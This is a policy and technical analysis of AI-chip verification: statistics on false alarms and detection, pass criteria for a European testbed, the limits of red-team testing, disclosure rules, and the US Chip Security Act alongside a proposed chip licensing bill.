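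Suppose the verifier checks both power and network traffic, and each check catches 90% of violations and gives one false alarm per 10,000 chips a day. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that both checks give one for the same chip on the same day is 1 in 100 million. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that would happen about once every 1,000 days.

| Rule for opening an investigation | False alarms a day in 100,000 chips | Violations caught |
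|---|---|---|
| Power check alone | 10 | 90% |
| Either check | About 20 | 99% |
| Both checks, if independent | 0.001 | 81% |
| Both checks, if a tenth of false alarms share a cause | About 1 | About 81% |

The last row shows that the benefit shrinks greatly if the two checks' false alarms sometimes share a cause. A faulty fan, for example, might slow a chip down, which changes both its power use and its traffic. If only one false alarm in ten has a cause like this, the two checks together give about 1,000 times as many false alarms as they would if their false alarms were independent. A software update could be worse, because it could set off both checks on every chip at once.

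Testers can look for shared causes by counting how often both checks raise false alarms together. If the checks were independent, a month-long test of 100,000 honest chips would have about a 3% chance of producing even one such double alarm. Several double alarms would be strong evidence of a common cause. The checks might also share a weakness that a cheater could exploit. For example, if the same server forwards both the power and the network records, somebody who controls that server may be able to defeat both checks.

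False alarms matter less when the violation is large. If an operator secretly trained on 8,000 chips, a check that catches 90% would flag 7,200 of them, far more than the usual ten false alarms a day. If the operator used only eight chips, the check would flag about seven. The verifier might not notice those, because the number of false alarms already varies by about three from day to day.

### The European project's pass marks

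Lucid has announced four criteria for passing the test at its European testbed. The system must estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10% on H100 benchmarks, detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location, and detect network traffic above approved limits. Lucid must also fix every software flaw rated "high" or "critical" that is found in the test.

Announcing the pass marks in advance is good practice, but most of them are loosely defined. The location mark doesn't specify how far the chips must move, how quickly the system must detect the move, or how many times it must succeed. Even if it detected 20 moves out of 20, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would detect at least 86% of similar moves. None of the marks covers false alarms, slowdown or leaked information.

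A pass mark for software flaws that relies on severity scores could let serious flaws through. These scores are usually lower when an attacker needs administrator access to exploit the flaw. In verification, the administrator may be the attacker, so a flaw scored "medium" could be enough to falsify every power reading. The red team should rate each flaw by whether it would let a false claim pass.

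A power estimate that meets the 10% mark may not show whether a developer kept to a limit. Suppose a developer's run must stay below 10^26 operations and the estimate is 9.5 × 10^25. With an error of up to 10% either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 8.6 × 10^25 to 1.06 × 10^26, so the run could have been under or over the limit. The verifier can be sure only if the estimate is below 9 × 10^25 or above 1.1 × 10^26.

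To be certain of passing the test, a developer would have to stop at about 8.2 × 10^25 operations. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it would have to stop after 24 days instead of 29. A developer that cheated could run for up to 35 days and still get an estimate in the uncertain range. If the rule only requires a report, the regulator could ask for one whenever the estimate is above 9 × 10^25. Enforcing a ban would require a better check of runs in the uncertain range, such as the chips' own operation counts.

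Using more chips won't necessarily reduce the error. If each chip's error were independent, a 10% error per chip would shrink to 0.1% in the total for 10,000 chips. But chips doing the same job probably err in the same direction, and an error caused by the job doesn't average out. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s, the results differed by only 2 to 3%, while changing the numbers being multiplied could double the energy per operation.

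The benchmarks also assume that the work is honest, but the same researchers hid work equal to 41% of an A100's capacity in their own tests. They calculate that the verifier couldn't rule out hidden work of up to 34%, even if it could rerun the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed. A system could therefore meet the 10% mark and still miss a large violation. A better mark would also limit the error when the red team chooses the jobs.

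### What an unsuccessful attack can't prove

If a random sample of 300 records contains no false ones, it puts a statistical upper limit on the share of all records that are false, because every record had the same chance of selection. Three hundred failed red-team attacks don't put a similar limit on a real attacker's chance of success, because the red team tried only the attacks its members thought of, and a real attacker will look for a different one.

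Suppose only one of 1,000 possible attacks works. A red team that tries 300 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it. An operator with more time can try all 1,000, find the one that works, and use it on every chip, so the verifier isn't protected even though 99.9% of attacks fail.

Rahman and Tajdari's results show how misleading an average can be. In each of five rounds, they improved their disguises and then their classifier. Against 20 families of disguise, each missing from the classifier's training examples, accuracy averaged 92.2% and was below 90% for only five families. But a cheater who knew these results would choose the family that the classifier handled worst, where it detected only 43% of training.

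An operator can also rehearse an attack on spare equipment, where the verifier never sees the failures, and wait until it works reliably before using it. This weakens the argument that the risk of a single mistake will deter a covert adversary, although a rehearsal can't reproduce random inspections or the guards at the real site.

Red-team tests are still worth doing, because a successful attack proves that the mechanism can be broken and an unsuccessful one gives a rough idea of how much effort cheating would take. Testers should report their effort in full, for example "six specialists with the complete design failed to break it in three months", rather than just call the mechanism "secure". Those six specialists put in one and a half person-years of work. A state that assigned 100 people for two years would put in more than 130 times as much.

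Time limits favour the builder, so the red team should get the source code, spare devices and help from engineers who have run the cluster, since a cheating operator would have all of these. One group could also attack with the access a single corrupt technician would have, to show how much security depends on the honesty of the staff.

AI makes a red team's budget harder to interpret. AI agents can search firmware for flaws around the clock, so the same money now buys many more attempts than it did a few years ago. They help less with physical attacks, such as drilling into an enclosure or replacing a seal. The budget should therefore include computing for AI agents as well as salaries, and testers should repeat the software attacks when much stronger models appear.

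### When a pass should lapse

A pass applies only to the version the testers attacked. New firmware can introduce a flaw or change a chip's normal power use, which could raise false alarms or hide training. The certificate should therefore list the hashes of the tested firmware. Attestation already reports the hashes of the firmware a chip is running, so the verifier can see when a chip is running firmware that wasn't tested.

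Full retests after every update would be too slow, especially when the update fixes a serious vulnerability. A practical rule would be to automatically run old attacks and positive controls within a day, then give the new version a provisional pass of perhaps 30 days. A change to the root of trust, the meter or the way devices exchange keys would require a new red-team test before the provisional pass expired.

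### From 16 chips to 100,000

To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are no more common than one per 10,000 chips a day, testers need about 30,000 chip-days without a false alarm. Lucid's 16 chips would take more than five years to reach that total. A thousand chips would take 30 days and cost about $1.4 million to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The real requirement is probably higher, because chips in one building share their software, cooling and power supply. Several shorter tests in different data centres would be better than one long test in a single data centre.

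Installation errors also matter more at scale. If each eight-chip server needed three added devices, 100,000 chips would need 37,500 devices. Even if installers fitted 99.9% of them correctly, about 38 would be installed incorrectly, and an inspector couldn't easily tell a careless mistake from a deliberate one. A mechanism that passes a test on 16 chips should therefore move to a test on about 1,000, with its own criteria for installation errors and repairs, and then to one on 10,000.

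A single meter for the whole facility would avoid many of these problems. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter designed to detect the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results. The meter examines five minutes of data at a time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each period. Judging each of the day's 288 periods separately would give almost three false alarms a day at a facility that does no training.

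The researchers instead combined the periods. They compared each one with 5,000 simulated honest periods to find p, roughly the share of honest periods that looked at least as suspicious, and gave it the score

e = 1/(2√p)

They multiplied the scores together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A typical honest period has a p of about 0.5 and a score of 0.71, which lowers the product. A period more suspicious than all 5,000 honest ones scores about 35, so two of those in a row at the start would raise an alarm. In theory, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at an honest facility is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, three of 2,000 honest days produced a false alarm.

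The method caught 87% of the best-hidden training runs within a day, and runs hidden this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. A test sheet should cover the method's limits. After a long period without cheating, the product is so small that new cheating would take a long time to raise it, so the verifier would have to restart the calculation regularly, perhaps every day. Harmless jobs with a similar rhythm also set off the alarm. The smallest training run the researchers tried to hide among other work used 20% of the facility's varying power, far more than the 1% in the example sheet. They have not yet tried the method on a real data centre.

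### What to publish, and who decides

Lucid and its host institute will publish the results whether the system passes or fails. A company has a reason to publish only its successes, and a regulator that sees only those will trust the mechanism too much.

Openness also lets other researchers find problems. Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings and two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson tried both versions on new recordings. The version trained on disguised examples caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it labelled every recording of a model processing prompts as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of those recordings, but missed the hardest of the three runs completely. Differences in the measuring equipment may partly explain these errors, but a regulator would need to know about the errors before using either version elsewhere.

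A published classifier also helps anyone who wants to evade it. The usual compromise in computer security is responsible disclosure, in which the tester tells the maker about a flaw privately and the details become public after a fixed time for repair, often 90 days. For verification, testers should publish at once that a claim has failed, along with the kind of attack and its consequences, because verifiers would otherwise go on relying on a mechanism that the testers knew was broken. Testers can hold back the working method, the keys and any customer data.

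Some flaws in silicon can't be repaired, so a 90-day deadline doesn't help. The full method may then have to stay secret until operators replace the chips. In the meantime, independent experts confirm the finding and the mechanism loses its pass.

The builder shouldn't have the final say on which results to withhold, because it could call any embarrassing result a security risk. The red team shouldn't decide alone either, since it gains prestige from publishing dramatic findings. A small panel named before the test, with members from the host institute, the regulator and an outside security group, could settle disputes within a set time. In an agreement between rival states, a government laboratory that finds a way to defeat the mechanism may want to keep it for its own side's use, so each state should also have its own red team and access to the same equipment.

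## Requiring the mechanisms by law

Nobody appears to have published a full test of this kind for location checks. But the US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some check on where exported AI chips are.

### From a House bill to the defence package

The idea came from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed computer chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) that May with Foster and six other members from both parties. The bill included tracking but did not require chips to be blocked from starting up without a license.

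The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker (*Chip Security Act*). In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting AI chips needs to be confident that they won't reach the Chinese military.

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-July the Act was due to go into the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. But the Senate had just failed to open debate on the defence bill because Democrats objected to its cost and to the war with Iran, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports.

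Support grew in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left the company after reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed over alleged chip smuggling to China, according to Infobae. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On 4 December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include the Act in the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland cited unnamed people, who described the changes to the Act as minimal.

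Both chambers still have to pass the package, and President Trump has to sign it. In November the administration had not endorsed the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful effort to remove a different chip bill from the defence package. The Act is still in the package after the negotiations in which the White House usually asks for final changes, so it will probably become law.

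### What the Act would require

Huizenga published a detailed text on 28 June 2026 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed change to the House defence bill. The final package may differ in details such as deadlines.

Under the June text, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce names. The rule covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not gaming chips, CPUs, network switches or any chip inside the United States. Exporters and chip designers such as Nvidia would do most of the work. Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, would be exempt.

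Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip.

| Accepted method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone periodically counts the chips at the approved site | Shows only what was there that day |
| Company statement | An American company, its subsidiary or another approved body periodically confirms that it still has all the chips | Depends on the company's honesty and records |
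| Timed reply | The chip answers a trusted landmark server | Can't reach a disconnected chip |
| Anything else | Commerce decides that the method gives "significant confidence" | Depends on how strict Commerce is |

The text calls the second method "attestation", which here means a statement by a company, not a report signed by a chip.

An exporter might therefore comply using only manual checks and signed paperwork. The stricter 2025 bill required every covered chip to have location verification before it left the country. Loosening this requirement makes the law much easier to obey, but it also allows methods that smugglers have already learned to deceive. According to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the Act, the defendants in one recent American case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one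 machine to another.

Much will depend on how Commerce uses its discretion. The June text allows different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so officials could accept a statement from a large American cloud company but demand timed replies from a new reseller in Malaysia. They could also keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user, much like the one Brass and Aarne proposed.

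If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the June text would give Commerce these deadlines:

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Publish draft rules |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule and begin to require the mechanisms |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | End of 2028 to end of 2031 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
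| Two years after an assessment | End of 2030, for the first one | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

Chips already installed abroad don't appear to need a mechanism until someone re-exports or transfers them, although Commerce could still ask where they are. The final rule may require companies to report a chip that fails its check, after they have had reasonable time to repair it.

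The June text neither requires nor bans kill switches. Under one clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Another clause preserves the department's other powers over exports. A future administration could try to use those powers to require a kill switch, and the Act would not clearly prevent this.

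The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the committee's version for Congress in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expects BIS, Commerce's export-control agency, to need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. That figure excludes anything exporters would spend on the mechanisms.

### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

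Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He sponsors the Act, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond when reporters asked about his account. But the account fits public events. Developers have demonstrated timed replies on H100s, and in November Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

"Infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, particularly for a text that also accepts audits and company statements. "Untested" is much fairer, because nobody has reported how often a check on AI chips in South-East Asia would fail an honest owner or pass a dishonest one. Fleet Intelligence doesn't settle this, because until recently its users were all volunteers.

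Supporters also say that existing chips need only new software. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed it was available. The H100 demonstration supports them on basic function, but not on security. New software can make a chip sign and return a message, but it can't make the chip's key harder to extract. Nvidia would also need to do some work on older models, since Fleet Intelligence doesn't yet attest Hopper chips such as the H100.

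The two sides also disagree about how much smuggling there is. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount. Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. That is roughly 80,000 a month, far more than CNAS's central estimate for 2024. Neither Epoch nor CNAS can count the chips directly. A register with regular checks would at least show how many chips go missing, which may be the Act's most useful result in its first year.

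### China's response, and sales elsewhere

By August 2025, less than three months after Huizenga introduced the bill, China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and said "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The Chinese government has since repeatedly denounced the Act and the two other chip bills in the defence package as an attempt to turn trade and technology into weapons.

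If a location check is published, the chip's owner knows about it and can watch its messages leave the building, so it is not a secret back door. But Nvidia would supply the firmware that sends those messages, and foreign buyers can't read most of it. Some policy experts also warned in 2025 that a tracking requirement would raise privacy concerns among customers and could lead to more intrusive controls on the chip.

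The Act can't reduce Nvidia's sales of advanced chips in China by much, because there are hardly any. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there, the best chip the US government allows it to sell in China, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Buyers in South-East Asia and the Gulf matter more. Some governments may not want the US to keep a register of their data centres, and they will notice that American owners are exempt from the checks. Huawei could try to attract these buyers with untracked chips. Nobody has measured how many would switch. A location check is a very small burden on the buyer, so most would probably accept one if Nvidia's chips were clearly better.

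Huang has argued that a comprehensive ban on sales to China could speed up the development of rival Chinese processors, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). His argument is against bans, and tracking could make some of them unnecessary. The June text tells Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. If Commerce relaxed them, an honest buyer might get chips sooner by agreeing to the checks. The text also lets Commerce waive the rules, but only if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its other powers can't deal with the competing foreign chips. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

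The Act's effect on later agreements between states is harder to judge. It would pay for things that an agreement could use, such as tested firmware, a register and officials who can tell a fault from a diversion. But Chinese officials would also learn to see verification in chips as a tool for keeping chips away from China, whereas a treaty needs both sides to submit to the same checks. This is a further reason to build treaty verification around devices that each side makes for itself. American negotiators would also find it easier to propose mutual checks if the location protocol were public and Congress had clearly ruled out using it to switch chips off.

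### Foster's licensing bill

Foster, by contrast, has announced that next year he will propose licences for operating advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. This revives the half of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the proposal has a better chance of a hearing than it had in 2025, though it would still need the president's signature.

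| | Location reporting | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Information about where a chip is | Control over whether it runs |
| If a smuggler takes the chip | The government learns that it has stopped answering | The chip stops working, if the mechanism holds |
| If the system fails by mistake | An honest owner has to answer questions | An honest owner loses the use of the chip |
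| What a thief of the central key could do | Perhaps fake some checks | License stolen chips, or shut down legitimate ones |

In the Malaysian case, a licence would have deterred smugglers much more than a location check, because chips that don't start without a licence can't easily be resold, whereas a smuggler can ignore a letter from BIS.

Foster's public description leaves important details open. Checking the licence only at startup wouldn't affect a chip that was already running, so the licence would also need an expiry date or a limit on use. The bill would have to specify who issues the licences and what happens to a hospital's chips when the licence server fails. It would also require the feature that China's regulator asked Nvidia about. Nvidia replied in 2025 that its chips have no kill switches, but under a law like this it could no longer say that about the chips it exports.

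### Should the law wait for the tests?

A premature rule could lead officials to rely on a mechanism that a determined smuggler could defeat. Companies would also build the mechanism into products and contracts, which would make it hard to replace. False alarms would take up the time of staff who should be catching smugglers. If each of the ten extra BIS staff closed one case every working day, they would close about 2,300 a year. With a million chips under the rule, a yearly fault rate of 0.23% per chip would keep all ten busy even with no smuggling. The load might be lighter, because one fault can cut off contact with every chip at a site and count as a single case, but nobody knows the fault rate. With the Clipper chip, the US government committed itself to a design before outsiders had examined it properly.

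There are also reasons not to delay a legal requirement. On Epoch's estimate, another year of testing could let about a million more chips through. Voluntary efforts have been slow. If Foster is right, Nvidia knew it could track its chips, yet it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers only when Congress was about to act. A legal deadline gives chip makers a reason to take part in tests and investors a reason to fund testbeds. Some evidence, such as how often chips in Malaysian data centres fail a check for innocent reasons, can be gathered only once the mechanisms are widely used.

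The June text is meant to do both by requiring an assessment before the rule. In that assessment, Commerce must recommend mechanisms that are feasible, affordable and effective at detecting diversion. But the text doesn't explicitly require a study of how easily owners could tamper with the mechanisms, or what it would cost to defeat them at scale, until the second assessment, which is due a year after the rule takes effect. The text also directs Commerce to support research where necessary, but doesn't set aside money for a testbed.

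Commerce could fix most of this without new legislation. During the first 210 days, it could test timed replies on 1,000 chips in several South-East Asian data centres for a month, while a red team tried to make chips elsewhere pass as those chips. Replying to a landmark takes almost none of a chip's time, so the owners could keep using the chips for their normal work, and the trial should cost far less than the $1.4 million needed to rent them. The results would arrive before the draft rules were due.

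The law can reasonably require location reporting before the full set of tests is complete, because a failed check leads to a question and Nvidia can fix bad firmware with an update. The June text also accepts audits and company statements, which exporters could use while engineers repaired a faulty check.

Licensing should wait for the testbed, because a licensing mistake stops an honest owner's work, and a stolen key could stop everyone's. Congress could still legislate early by funding the tests, writing the pass marks into the law and making licences compulsory only for chip models whose mechanism has passed. But a chip maker that disliked licensing would then have an incentive to keep failing the tests, so the law would need a default for models that hadn't passed by a fixed date, such as frequent inspections at the exporter's expense.
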